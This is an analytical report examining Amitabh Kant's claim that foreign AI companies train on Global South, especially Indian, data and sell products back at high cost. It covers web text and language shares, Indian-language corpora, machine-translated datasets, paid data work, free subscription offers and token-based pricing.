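Disclosure laws in Europe and California have made companies reveal a little about how they use chatbot conversations to train models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must state in a public summary whether they trained a model on data from user interactions. The law firm Shoosmiths says the summary should also cover the linguistic and demographic characteristics of the data. But developers report the amount of text in the summary using three broad bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

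Compliance is also patchy. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all later releases in its lifecycle. In California, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names users as a source of data but gives no breakdown by country or language.

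Measuring India's contribution requires knowing how many Indian conversations remain after opt-outs and business exemptions, and how many of those the company selects for training. India's share of the selected conversations could differ greatly from its share of the usable ones. Suppose India accounts for 15 per cent of the usable conversations. If the company picks Indian chats at three times the rate of others, because it is short of data in Indian languages, India's share of the training set is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.85), or 35 per cent. If it picks them at a third of the rate, the share is 6 per cent. Google could probably produce such a count from the location data it keeps with reviewed chats. OpenAI could do so only if it records the country before it detaches a chat from the account.

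OpenAI would also have to separate the conversations it used as examples from those it used as ratings or tests, since a few thousand corrected answers in Marathi may affect the model more than millions of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. No count would measure that effect. To measure it, OpenAI would have to repeat the post-training without the Indian conversations and compare the two versions on Indian languages, local tasks and everything else. The company already tests many training changes separately before combining them, so the method would not be new to it. The comparison should use the complete mixture of training data, because the changes in the April 2025 update had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone.

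## Web text, published datasets and paid data work

Conversations are a small part of a model's training data. Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, so people in the Global South contribute to it mainly through writing that ends up online. Outsiders can check this part of Kant's claim better than the part about conversations, because much of the web text is free to download.

### Web text by language and place

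Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by a non-profit of the same name. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) sampled 100,000 of its longer documents and identified the language of each. English accounted for 43 per cent, followed by Russian with 9.8 per cent and German with 6.4. No Indian language was in the top ten, and all of them share the remaining 15.3 per cent with Arabic, Indonesian, Swahili and many others. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Indian AI company Krutrim, puts all the Indian languages together at less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl. It notes that Hindi is not among the archive's top twenty languages, although it is the third most spoken in the world.

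Developers filter this text heavily before training, and few publish the language shares of what remains. Takase and Honda estimated the shares from the models' output. A pretrained model given no prompt produces text resembling what it trained on, so they had each model generate 100,000 passages and counted how many were in each language. The table gives their results for Common Crawl and three open-weight models.

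| Source | English | Chinese | Spanish and Portuguese | Languages outside the crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Meta did publish the shares for an older model, Llama 2, and the method's ranking of the languages was close to the real one, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). This checks the order of the languages better than the size of each share, so the small percentages are rough. The method also works less well after post-training, so it suits ChatGPT and Claude poorly, because the public can use only the finished assistants. Still, all three models appear to have trained on a mixture with a much higher share of English than the web has. Little or none of the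 web text in the Global South's smaller languages reached them.

Web addresses give a second, cruder measure. In Common Crawl's 2026 data, African domain endings account for 0.61 per cent of pages, South American ones for 2.97 per cent, Asian ones for 8.89 per cent and European ones for 29.70 per cent. Japan makes up 2.53 points of the Asian figure. India's .in is not among the sixteen most common endings over the archive's history. The continental figures are minimums, because nearly 45 per cent of pages use .com or .net and could come from anywhere, including the many Indian newspapers and companies that use .com.

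### How much text there is in Indian languages

The best-known public collection of text in Indian languages is Sangraha, which AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, built with several partners. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives its size as 251 billion tokens across 22 languages. Manoj and colleagues compared this with the 5 to 15 trillion tokens generally available for English, 20 to 60 times as much.

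The real gap is wider, because people wrote only about a third of Sangraha.

| Part of Sangraha | Tokens (billions) | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 64.3 | Websites that volunteers checked, scanned books and documents, transcripts of speech |
| Unverified | 24.3 | Other web text, filtered automatically |
| Synthetic | 162.7 | English Wikimedia pages, translated by machine |

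The human-written parts total 88.6 billion tokens, including 12.8 billion in English. That leaves about 76 billion in Indian languages, so English has between 66 and 200 times as much. Hindi has 25 billion human-written tokens and Bengali 16 billion, while Dogri has about 60,000, roughly the length of a novella.

More text exists than AI4Bharat collected. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) lists a private corpus of 2,624 billion tokens, labelled as human-written, used to train Param-2, a model from the Indian BharatGen project. This is about 35 times the size of the human-written Indian-language text in AI4Bharat's Sangraha dataset, but nobody outside the project can check what the corpus contains. The public web has far less. According to the same paper, FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, has over 14 trillion words of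 English, while its multilingual counterpart has 11.17 billion words of Hindi, or about 1,250 English words for each Hindi one.

Indian developers face the same shortage. English made up 3.48 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens for BharatGen's first model, according to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), and 54.66 per cent of the main training mixture described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

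A small share of the text could still matter a lot, depending on what the model learns from it. Takase and Honda compared models trained on very different amounts of Japanese text. Mathematics and general-knowledge scores in Japanese depended mostly on the total computation used for training across all languages. Scores on questions about Japanese culture depended on the computation used for Japanese text alone, and rose by roughly the same number of points each time that computation doubled.

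Llama-3.1-Swallow, one of the models tested, is a small Llama model that its developers trained further on 210 billion tokens of Japanese. This training raised its score on a Japanese quiz from 27.5 to 65.5 per cent, but its score on school mathematics problems in Japanese only from 53.2 to 60.0 per cent.

Indian languages seem to follow the same pattern for mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 solved 95.6 per cent of the school problems in English, 84.0 per cent in Telugu and 83.2 per cent in Bengali, even though the languages outside the crawl's top ten together made up only about 1 per cent of the estimated training text. The model must have learned most of its arithmetic from other languages. Takase and Honda ran the cultural tests only for Japanese, and the models differed in many ways besides their Japanese text, so it is an extrapolation to say that knowledge of Tamil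 films or Marathi proverbs also depends on text in those languages. The extrapolation seems safe, because a model could not learn most of that knowledge anywhere else.

Text in Indian languages teaches models about India and how Indians write, so Kant's claim is correct in that sense. But the models became good at mathematics with hardly any of this text, so the claim is wrong if it means that the text made them capable in general.

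### Indian writing in English

English text written in India may be the country's largest contribution, but none of these counts measure it separately. The software that sorts web pages by language labels a Delhi High Court judgment, a cricket report from Chennai and a Bengaluru programmer's answer on a coding forum as English, the same label it gives a page written in Ohio.

Two collections of Indian web text suggest that the missing amount is large. AI4Bharat's earlier corpus, described in *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022), contains 20.9 billion tokens, of which 6.5 billion, or 31 per cent, are English from Indian websites. The verified part of Sangraha contains slightly more English than Hindi. Both teams mainly sought text in Indian languages, so English probably makes up a larger share of what Indians publish than of these collections.

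Nobody has measured how much of the English web Indians wrote, but even a small share would exceed all the web text in Indian languages. English makes up 43 per cent of Common Crawl and Indian languages less than 1 per cent, so if Indians wrote 2.3 per cent of the English pages, those pages would outnumber all the Indian-language pages in the crawl. In tokens, 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token English corpus is 150 billion, about twice the human-written Indian-language text in the Sangraha dataset. A share of a few per cent is plausible because India has a large English-language press, and its higher courts, universities and software companies work largely in English.

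Spelling gives weak evidence of how much Indian writing is in training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as different spellings of the same word, and measured how often each form appeared in training data. In C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, 75 per cent of the spellings were American and 25 per cent British. All six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they examined favoured American forms. British conventions are standard in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand as well as Britain, so Indian writers account for an unknown part of the British share. Text by Indians who use American spelling, as many programmers do, is counted as American.

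The study also found that models write American English by default, and sometimes even when the user asks for something else. A model may therefore have learned English partly from an Indian newspaper without its writing showing any sign of it.

Kant's claim that US models are "trained" on Global South data is strongest for Indian English text. This text is part of the English from which models learn general knowledge, reasoning and programming, and there is probably much more of it than text in Indian languages. It is also the easiest kind of Indian text to replace, because a developer without it would lose a good deal of information about India but would still have trillions of tokens of other English text for training.

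### Who makes the published datasets

Developers also use datasets that universities, companies and volunteers have published. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, has done the largest audit of these. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,916 public datasets from 659 organisations in 67 countries. The researchers traced each dataset back through its earlier versions by hand and recorded the headquarters country of each organisation behind it.

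North American and European organisations made the datasets that hold 93 per cent of the text tokens, 61 per cent of the hours of speech and 60 per cent of the hours of video. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of each. Asian organisations accounted for 39 per cent of the hours of speech, but most of that came from a single collection called YODAS.

Longpre and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and approaches 1 when a single country contributes everything. The coefficient was 0.92 for text, and it had not fallen significantly since 2013 for any of the three kinds of data, although the number of countries represented kept rising. The datasets from newly represented countries were too small to offset the large ones from countries already represented.

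The audit attributes less than 0.2 per cent of the data to Africa and South America together, but this does not refute Kant's claim, because the audit credits each dataset to the organisation that released it for machine learning, whoever wrote the text. If a laboratory in California packages the Swahili Wikipedia for training, all of that text counts as North American. This greatly affects the totals, because encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply over 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens in the audit, and Wikipedia's editors live all over the world.

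The text part of the audit also covers only post-training datasets, and most of the recent ones were released between 2022 and April 2024. It leaves out web-scale pretraining collections and everything companies keep private, including chatbot conversations and examples they buy from contractors.

The answer depends heavily on what is counted. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined pictures of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and beaches, in three large collections and worked out which country each caption referred to. Among English captions that mentioned a place, the United States, Britain and Canada had 48 per cent, Africa 3.8 per cent and South America 1.8 per cent. Africa and South America are still badly underrepresented, but their shares are many times larger than the 0.2 per cent in the audit. The two studies cover different material, so the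 figures are not directly comparable, and more than half of the captions named no place. But the figures fit the simple explanation that organisations elsewhere often collect and publish material about Africa and South America.

A country's share of the pictures was also strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.82). Shares varied with the language of the captions too, and South America's was 26.4 per cent for Spanish captions.

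The audit therefore supports a different complaint from Kant's, that organisations in rich countries decide what goes into most public datasets, which languages they cover and under what licence others may use them. The audit cannot show whether the words and pictures came from the Global South.

### English text translated into Indian languages

Kant described data flowing out of India and products flowing back, but a good deal of data now flows into India too. In 2026 AI4Bharat and NVIDIA, the American company that makes most AI processors, released a corpus of about 2.83 trillion tokens, all machine-translated from English, that covers all 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. They describe it as the largest openly released pretraining corpus for Indian languages.

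For the twelve languages that make up most of the corpus, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, the work was done in four steps by Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google:

1. Gemma translates a whole English document, leaving computer code, formulas and web addresses unchanged.
2. It compares the translation with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
3. If the score is below 75, it rewrites the translation using its own list of errors and scores it again. Documents that still fall short are thrown out.
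4. It converts some of the accepted translations into Latin letters, since many Indians type their languages that way.

A specialised translation model, Bodhan-MT, handled the other ten languages, with Gemma checking the results.

The total makes the corpus look richer than it is. The text in each of the twelve main languages was translated from 104 to 118 billion tokens of English, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) warns that these inputs may overlap. If the overlap is large, much of the corpus is the same content repeated in twelve languages. Translation also inflates the count because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks some Indian scripts into very small pieces. On average, one token of English becomes 1.3 tokens of Hindi but 7.6 tokens of Manipuri. About two-fifths of the English material consists of questions and answers that a model generated from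 web pages, rather than ordinary web text.

The quality is hard to judge from outside. Gemma evaluated its own translations and may have rated them too highly. When the developers planted errors, it was worst at detecting missing information and leftover English words. People reviewed 92 Hindi documents at first and more samples later, but human checks do not yet cover all the languages equally.

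Even so, training on data of this kind appears to work. NVIDIA gave its Nemotron 3.5 Super model an extra training stage of 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of which were a mix of translated and human-written text in Indian languages. The model's scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, with school mathematics, for example, rising from 72.7 to 82.5 per cent. NVIDIA saw no decline on its English tests. It did not test the translated and human-written text separately in this model, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

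NVIDIA's work also includes a documented case of an American company improving its models with Indian data, as Kant described. In separate experiments, the company trained smaller Nemotron models on a mixture that included Sangraha's human-written text, which Indian researchers and volunteers had gathered and published under a permissive licence that let NVIDIA use it without paying. The second half of Kant's claim, that the models are sold back at high cost, does not fit this case. NVIDIA gives away the translated corpus and the weights of Nemotron 3.5, and the Indian laboratory that built Sangraha was its partner. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to give the corpus away, since anyone who trains a model on it needs processors, which NVIDIA sells.

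Indian companies import English content in the same way. Krutrim's BhashaKritika contains about 540 billion synthetic tokens in ten Indian languages. Krutrim generated it with its own models and models from Google and Meta. About 383 billion tokens were generated from English documents and another 55 billion are direct translations of English synthetic text. Together they make up about 81 per cent of the total. Only 63 billion tokens were generated from documents in Indian languages.

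By volume, most public training text in Indian languages is now translated from English. The 2.83 trillion translated tokens are about 37 times the human-written Indian-language text in Sangraha, though the two counts use different tokenizers. Translated text can teach a model chemistry in Kannada but, like other synthetic text, little about how a ration card works. The translations therefore reduce a foreign company's need for ordinary Indian text, but it still has to get local knowledge from Indians.

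### Paid data work

Data work is paid human labour that produces or labels training data. Workers write example answers, rate a model's replies, draw outlines around objects in photographs and sort harmful material into categories. Much of this work takes place in India, Kenya and the Philippines. Some Indian workers now let companies film them doing manual tasks so that robots can be trained to copy the movements. In principle, the Global South's contribution is easier to trace in data work than in web text, because a data worker has an employer, a contract and a wage.

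AI companies tend to buy data work through contractors, so the link between the companies and the workers is often hidden. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2026), an Indian advocacy group, wrote after the New Delhi summit that thousands of Indians do annotation and content moderation for large technology companies abroad. The group says most of them are rural women from oppressed castes. The moderators watch hours of footage of sexual abuse and fatal accidents and categorise it so that AI systems can learn to recognise violence and abuse.

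This is a serious allegation about working conditions, but weak evidence about the economics. The group names no employers and gives no wages, and "thousands" could mean a small part of the industry or most of it. It made the point in passing, in an article that mainly attacked the summit and the government's AI spending.

Paid data work affects the finished product. If a moderator in Jharkhand marks ten thousand video clips as violent or harmless, a developer can train a small program, called a classifier, to predict her labels for new clips. The developer pays for her labels once and can then run the classifier on millions of other clips. It can remove violent material from the next model's training data, or block it in the model's output, for users in every country.

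Data work fits Kant's word "refined" better than web text does, because it feeds post-training. However, the Canadian regulators' account of OpenAI's paid trainers does not identify their country. Two parts of Kant's argument also do not apply to data work. He said in 2025 that the companies were using data "at zero cost", but data workers are paid, so the complaint has to be that they earn too little for what their work is worth or that the work harms them. The companies also often buy labour rather than local knowledge. A worker in Nairobi who compares two English answers about Shakespeare contributes her skill and time, but the resulting data contains nothing about Kenya.

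The Data Provenance audit would also miss her, because it would count her ratings as North American if a company in San Francisco released them as a public dataset. Africa's share of less than 0.2 per cent is therefore compatible with a large African workforce helping to make American companies' datasets, but it is not evidence that one exists.

Some people who prepare Indian data earn nothing from it. Volunteers checked websites for Sangraha, a public resource that foreign companies can use on the same terms as Indian ones. Karya, whose representative sat on the panel with Kant, pays its contributors. A developer abroad can use the volunteers' work for free but has to pay for Karya's, even when the Marathi sentences are equally good.

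## What AI products cost users in India and other poorer countries

When Kant predicted very high prices, millions of Indians were using AI plans for free that normally cost money. The giveaways began in July 2025, when the mobile operator Airtel offered its customers a year of Perplexity Pro. OpenAI then made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, free for a year to Indians who signed up from 4 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). Google also offered 18 free months of Google AI Pro to customers of Jio, Airtel's larger rival. That bundle included Google's latest Gemini model, higher limits on making images and video, and two terabytes of online storage, according to Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India*.

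| Plan | Who could claim it | Free for | List price | First renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel customers, until 16 January 2026 | 12 months | About ₹17,000 a year | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | New sign-ups in India | 12 months | ₹399 a month | November 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans | 18 months | ₹1,950 a month | Spring 2027 |

Perplexity had stopped accepting Airtel customers a month before Kant spoke, but those who had already signed up kept their full year. The companies could also train on users' chats unless the users opted out. Mohammad Faisal, chief analyst at the research firm TechArc, thought this was the main purpose of the offers. In Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, he said the companies were collecting more detailed data about Indian users for now and that "monetisation will follow later", which is close to Kant's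 view.

### When the free year ended

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Unless the user cancels, the plan renews at ₹399 a month, or about $4.20, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI charged the same price when it launched the plan in India in August 2025.

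Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* describes a discount on ChatGPT Go, reportedly offered to some users who try to cancel, that lowers the price to ₹99 a month for three months. Users were advising each other to complain about the price in the cancellation survey and say they were moving to Gemini. OpenAI has not said whether the discount is meant to keep customers. If it is, competition from Google is already holding the price down.

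OpenAI also uses ads to earn money from these users. In August 2026 it announced ads in India for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* reported that there were more than 50 brands and that the more expensive plans remain free of ads. A Go subscriber therefore pays the 2025 price for a product that now carries ads, which makes the plan somewhat worse value.

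Perplexity's free years began to expire earlier, in July 2026, so there is more evidence of what its users did. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reported estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Indians downloaded the app 56 million times in the seven months the offer was open and 3.3 million times in the next six. Monthly users averaged 2.6 million in the first half of 2025, peaked at 22 million that October and stood at about 14 million in July 2026.

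Perplexity's app revenue in India rose by about 60 per cent after its free offer closed to new users. Some of this increase may come from people who forgot to cancel, because the free subscriptions renewed automatically and Sensor Tower cannot distinguish these users from those who chose to pay. Padmanabhan (2026) had reported in January, in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file*, that new billing rules at Perplexity had angered Airtel customers who thought their year was simply free.

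The amounts are very small. Appfigures, another tracking firm, estimated Perplexity's mobile revenue in India at $156,000 in July 2026 after app store commissions, or about one cent per monthly user. Roughly 10,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in that much, which is fewer than one user in a thousand. The estimate leaves out anyone who pays on Perplexity's website, but revenue per user would still be very small unless those customers outnumbered the app's many times over. Faisal had suggested that 10 or 20 per cent of India's internet users might eventually pay for AI. With about a billion internet subscribers, that would be 100 to 200 million people.

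The free offers also cost the companies some existing sales. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT Go helped it double its paying subscribers in India, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Go for free in India for a year*, and a few weeks later it made the plan free there. India's downloads of generative AI apps grew by 207 per cent in 2025, according to Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026). But The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* reported that spending inside the apps fell by 22 per cent in November and 18 per cent in December.

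### How free access could lead to high prices

Kant's forecast will come true only if foreign companies first give AI away, Indians come to depend on it, local competitors fail because they cannot match a price of zero, and the foreign companies then charge high prices to users who have no alternative. Free access is well documented, but there is little evidence for the later steps.

*Free Intelligence*, an editorial in The Statesman, argued that people will find it inconvenient to switch once these tools are part of daily life. Perplexity's monthly users had fallen 37 per cent from their peak by July 2026, while the app was still free for most of them, which suggests a weak habit. Five times as many people used the app that month as before the Airtel offer, but this is not clear evidence of a habit, because most Airtel customers who had signed up after July 2025 still had free access.

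Google's bundle is more likely to keep its users because it includes storage. A user can switch chatbots in a minute, but moving two terabytes of family photographs takes days and requires space elsewhere. Harveen Singh Chadha of Sarvam made this point about the Jio offer, predicting that people, especially young people, would start paying before they would delete or move their files. The first Jio customers will have to decide in spring 2027, when the plan's list price of ₹1,950 a month is due. Their decisions will be a better test of Kant's forecast than ₹399 renewals.

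There is little sign so far that the offers have driven Indian companies out of business. Ankush Sabharwal, who founded the Indian chatbot company CoRover.ai, expected some short-term effects, mainly on how startups understand the market and look for partners. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the advisory firm Greyhound Research was more worried, and argued that Jio customers would default to Gemini and Airtel customers to Perplexity, leaving users with little real choice. Airtel's customers did not default to Perplexity. Its monthly users in India peaked at the equivalent of about 6 per cent of Airtel's 360 million customers, and ChatGPT had several times as many users.

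The loss of competitors matters because raising prices gains a company little if its subscribers can switch. Suppose a company spends ₹100 a month on each user (the costs and percentages here are invented), so a free year costs it ₹1,200 per person. After that year, one user in 20 pays ₹399 a month and the rest leave. The company earns ₹299 a month above its costs from each subscriber, or about ₹15 for every person it originally served, so it takes 80 months to recover the ₹1,200. If it doubles the price and keeps every subscriber, it takes only 34 months. If the increase drives half of them to a competitor, it still takes 69 months. Advertising is a safer way to recover the money, because it also brings in revenue from people who never pay.

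Indian commentators mention Jio most often as a precedent. It launched in 2016 with free calls and several months of free mobile internet, and started charging once people relied on the service. Several competing operators merged or closed over the following years, as Kant's sequence would predict. Yet mobile data in India is still cheap, and The Statesman's editorial lists low data costs among the country's attractions for AI companies. Jio's launch shows that a giveaway can reshape a market without making the product expensive. AI companies may also find it harder to keep competitors out, since a new mobile operator needs radio spectrum and towers across the country, while a new chatbot company can rent processors and start from an open-weight model.

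### What Indians and Americans pay

Americans contribute far more to ChatGPT's revenue than Indians do. By August 2025, India accounted for 13.7 per cent of ChatGPT app installs and the United States for 10.3 per cent, but American users had provided over 38 per cent of the revenue, according to Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs* (2025). Americans had spent about $10 per download, against a world average of $2.91. On these figures, an American download brought in more than five times as much as the average download elsewhere.

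The report did not include India's spending per download, which was probably very low. TechRepublic's *India’s App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* puts spending across all apps at about $0.03 per download in India and more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America. AI companies face the same reluctance to pay as other app sellers in India.

Americans could bring in more revenue per user because the same plan costs them more, or because more of them subscribe and they choose more expensive plans. List prices show that some plans cost more in America, while others don't. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Go* (Miller, 2026) gave the American price of Go as $8 a month, nearly twice the Indian price. Google's *Do more with AI for less* introduced a competing plan in India, Google AI Plus, at ₹399, with the first six months at ₹199. Anthropic gave Indians no discount when it introduced rupee prices for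 Claude in 2026. The prices below come from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Launches India Pricing for Claude AI Plans*, and the comparison with America comes from the technology site The State of AI.

| Plan | India, per month | In dollars | United States, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | ₹399 | $4.20 | $8 |
| Claude Pro, billed yearly | ₹2,000 | $21 | $17 |
| Claude Max, cheaper version | ₹11,999 | $125 | $100 |

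Anthropic's Indian prices include tax, unlike its American ones. Adding India's 18 per cent goods and services tax to the American prices would raise $17 to about $20 and $100 to $118, which leaves Indians paying roughly 5 per cent more than Americans. Indians therefore get no discount on Claude's bigger plans, although they get a large one on ChatGPT's small plan. The expensive version of Claude Max costs ₹23,999 a month, which almost any Indian household would consider very high.

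### Prices and incomes

A subscription with the same price everywhere takes up a much larger share of income in poorer countries. The table uses rounded World Bank figures for economic output per person in 2024, divided by twelve to give a monthly amount. Most people in each country earn less than this average, so the table understates the burden on a typical household.

| Country | Output per person, per month | $20 as a share | Price that would take the American share |
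|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,150 | 0.3% | $20.00 |
| India | $225 | 9% | $0.63 |
| Kenya | $183 | 11% | $0.51 |

A chatbot that took 9 per cent of average monthly output per person in the United States would cost about $640 a month. ChatGPT Go, at ₹399 a month, takes a little under 2 per cent of average monthly output per person in India, about seven times the share that a $20 plan takes in the United States. The more expensive version of Claude Max costs more than the average monthly output per person in India.

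On Kant's panel, Kenyan technology envoy Philip Thigo called for differentiated pricing, with the $20 ChatGPT plan in mind. He said Kenya is among the largest users of those subscriptions, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models, Says Amitabh Kant* (2026). Drug makers and streaming services already charge less in poorer countries. Netflix, for example, attracted Indian viewers with phone-only plans, some for as little as ₹149 a month.

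Charging less in poorer countries can benefit the seller as well as the buyer. If a plan costs $3 a month to provide and few Kenyans will pay $20 for it, the company earns more by selling it to many of them at $6, as long as Americans cannot buy the Kenyan version. The cost of answering each question limits how low the price can go. A price of 51 cents a month would be the same share of output per person in Kenya as $20 is in the United States, but a company charging that little would probably lose money on heavy users.

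OpenAI was already moving in the direction Thigo wanted. By January 2026, a month before he spoke, it had extended ChatGPT Go, its cheaper plan, to more than 170 countries. Miller described Go as offering expanded access to GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, with higher limits than the free plan. But Thigo's complaint was about the $20 plan, which gives access to more advanced models than Go does, and a discount on Go does not make that plan more affordable.

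### Why AI gets cheaper while the best plans get dearer

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a developer ₹130 today would cost ₹10 in a year and less than ₹1 in two. A company trying to charge India a very high price for today's AI abilities would have to do so while the cost of supplying them fell sharply for both it and its competitors.

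Open-weight models make this harder still. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. If the gap is six months and costs keep falling 13-fold a year, costs fall 3.6-fold (the square root of 13) in that time, so a customer who waits six months can get today's leading performance for about 28 per cent of today's cost. Closed companies can still charge extra for being ahead and for the trouble of switching.

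The estimate is for the cost of answering benchmark questions, though, and subscribers' bills have not fallen at the same rate. ChatGPT Go cost ₹399 in both August 2025 and November 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance would have fallen about 25-fold over those 15 months. Either OpenAI passed the saving on through better models and higher limits, or it kept part of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

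The cost of using the best available AI can rise at the same time, because next year's best model will be a different product. The cost of a task is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token. Suppose this year's best model solves a problem with 2,000 tokens at ₹1 per thousand, so the answer costs ₹2. A year later, another model does equally well for about 15 paise, so someone satisfied with that quality pays 92 per cent less. But the new best model generates 30,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. At ₹1 per thousand, that costs ₹30, so someone who always wants the best model pays 15 times as much as the year before.

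Companies already divide their products along these lines. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, all users got the model, but only subscribers to the most expensive individual plan got the version that reasons for longer. Anthropic sells Claude Max to developers, researchers and others who need more usage than Claude Pro allows.

Whether Kant's forecast comes true depends on the buyer. A farmer who wants to know why his cotton leaves are curling needs only a good enough answer, and the price of that is falling very fast. A software company in Pune that bids against one in Texas has to match whatever its competitor uses, so when the price of the best model rises, it must pay more or lose contracts. The Texan company pays the same price in dollars but charges its clients American rates. For Indian businesses like this, Kant's "very high cost" is a reasonable worry, and more competition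 among older or smaller models does not remove it.

### The language surcharge

Paying by the token costs developers more in most Indian languages than in English, because the same message takes more tokens. For text of a given length,

*cost = number of words × fertility × price per token*

where fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The difference arises when a developer builds the tokenizer. Most tokenizers start from single bytes, the basic units of computer storage. The developer's software then finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A common English word soon becomes a single token. Each Malayalam character takes up three bytes to begin with, and if the sample contains little Malayalam, most of its words remain in fragments.

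*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes how the Indian company Gnani.ai added 32,000 tokens, chosen mainly for eight Indian languages, to an NVIDIA tokenizer. Average fertility, the number of tokens per word, fell from 3.55 to 2.18 in those languages. Gnani's comparison does not cover English, so the first row of the table uses OpenAI's old rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The last column assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

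| Language and tokenizer | Tokens per word | Tokens for 1,000 words | Compared with English | Cost of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, rule of thumb | 1.33 | 1,333 | 1.0 | $133 |
| Hindi, NVIDIA's original | 2.05 | 2,051 | 1.5 | $205 |
| Hindi, extended by Gnani | 1.66 | 1,657 | 1.2 | $166 |
| Malayalam, NVIDIA's original | 4.97 | 4,965 | 3.7 | $497 |
| Malayalam, extended by Gnani | 2.77 | 2,768 | 2.1 | $277 |

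The Malayalam rows exaggerate the surcharge somewhat, because a thousand words of Malayalam hold more meaning than a thousand words of English. Malayalam adds case endings and other suffixes to words where English uses separate words. A fair comparison has to use the same message in both languages. If we assume that 700 Malayalam words can translate 1,000 English ones, the translation takes about 3,480 tokens on NVIDIA's original tokenizer, which is 2.6 times as many as the English text rather than 3.7 times.

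OpenAI made such a comparison in May 2024, when it introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. A sample passage went from 90 tokens to 31 in Hindi, from 116 to 35 in Tamil, and from 27 to 24 in English. Hindi had needed more than three times as many tokens as English, and with the new tokenizer it needed about 30 per cent more. One short passage is a small sample, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since. Still, the Hindi result agrees with the ratio of 1.3 that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found when they translated billions of tokens of English. Google and Anthropic offer developers token-counting tools, so an Indian company can measure the surcharge on its own text before it chooses a supplier.

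Text typed in Latin letters can cost more than text in the native script because it can take more tokens. On Gnani's extended tokenizer, Hindi takes 2.73 tokens per word in Latin letters and 1.65 in its native script, while Marathi takes 3.77 and 1.94. Tamil is the worst case, at 5.96 and 2.31. Gnani converted the text by fixed rules, but people spell less regularly on their phones, so the figures for real messages may differ.

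Someone on a flat monthly plan isn't billed for this surcharge, but the fragments fill the model's limited memory for a conversation sooner, and answers take longer to generate. A startup in Kochi that builds a Malayalam service on a foreign model pays the surcharge on both questions and answers. It may pay less than the table implies if the model reasons in English before replying in Malayalam, since those hidden reasoning tokens carry no surcharge.

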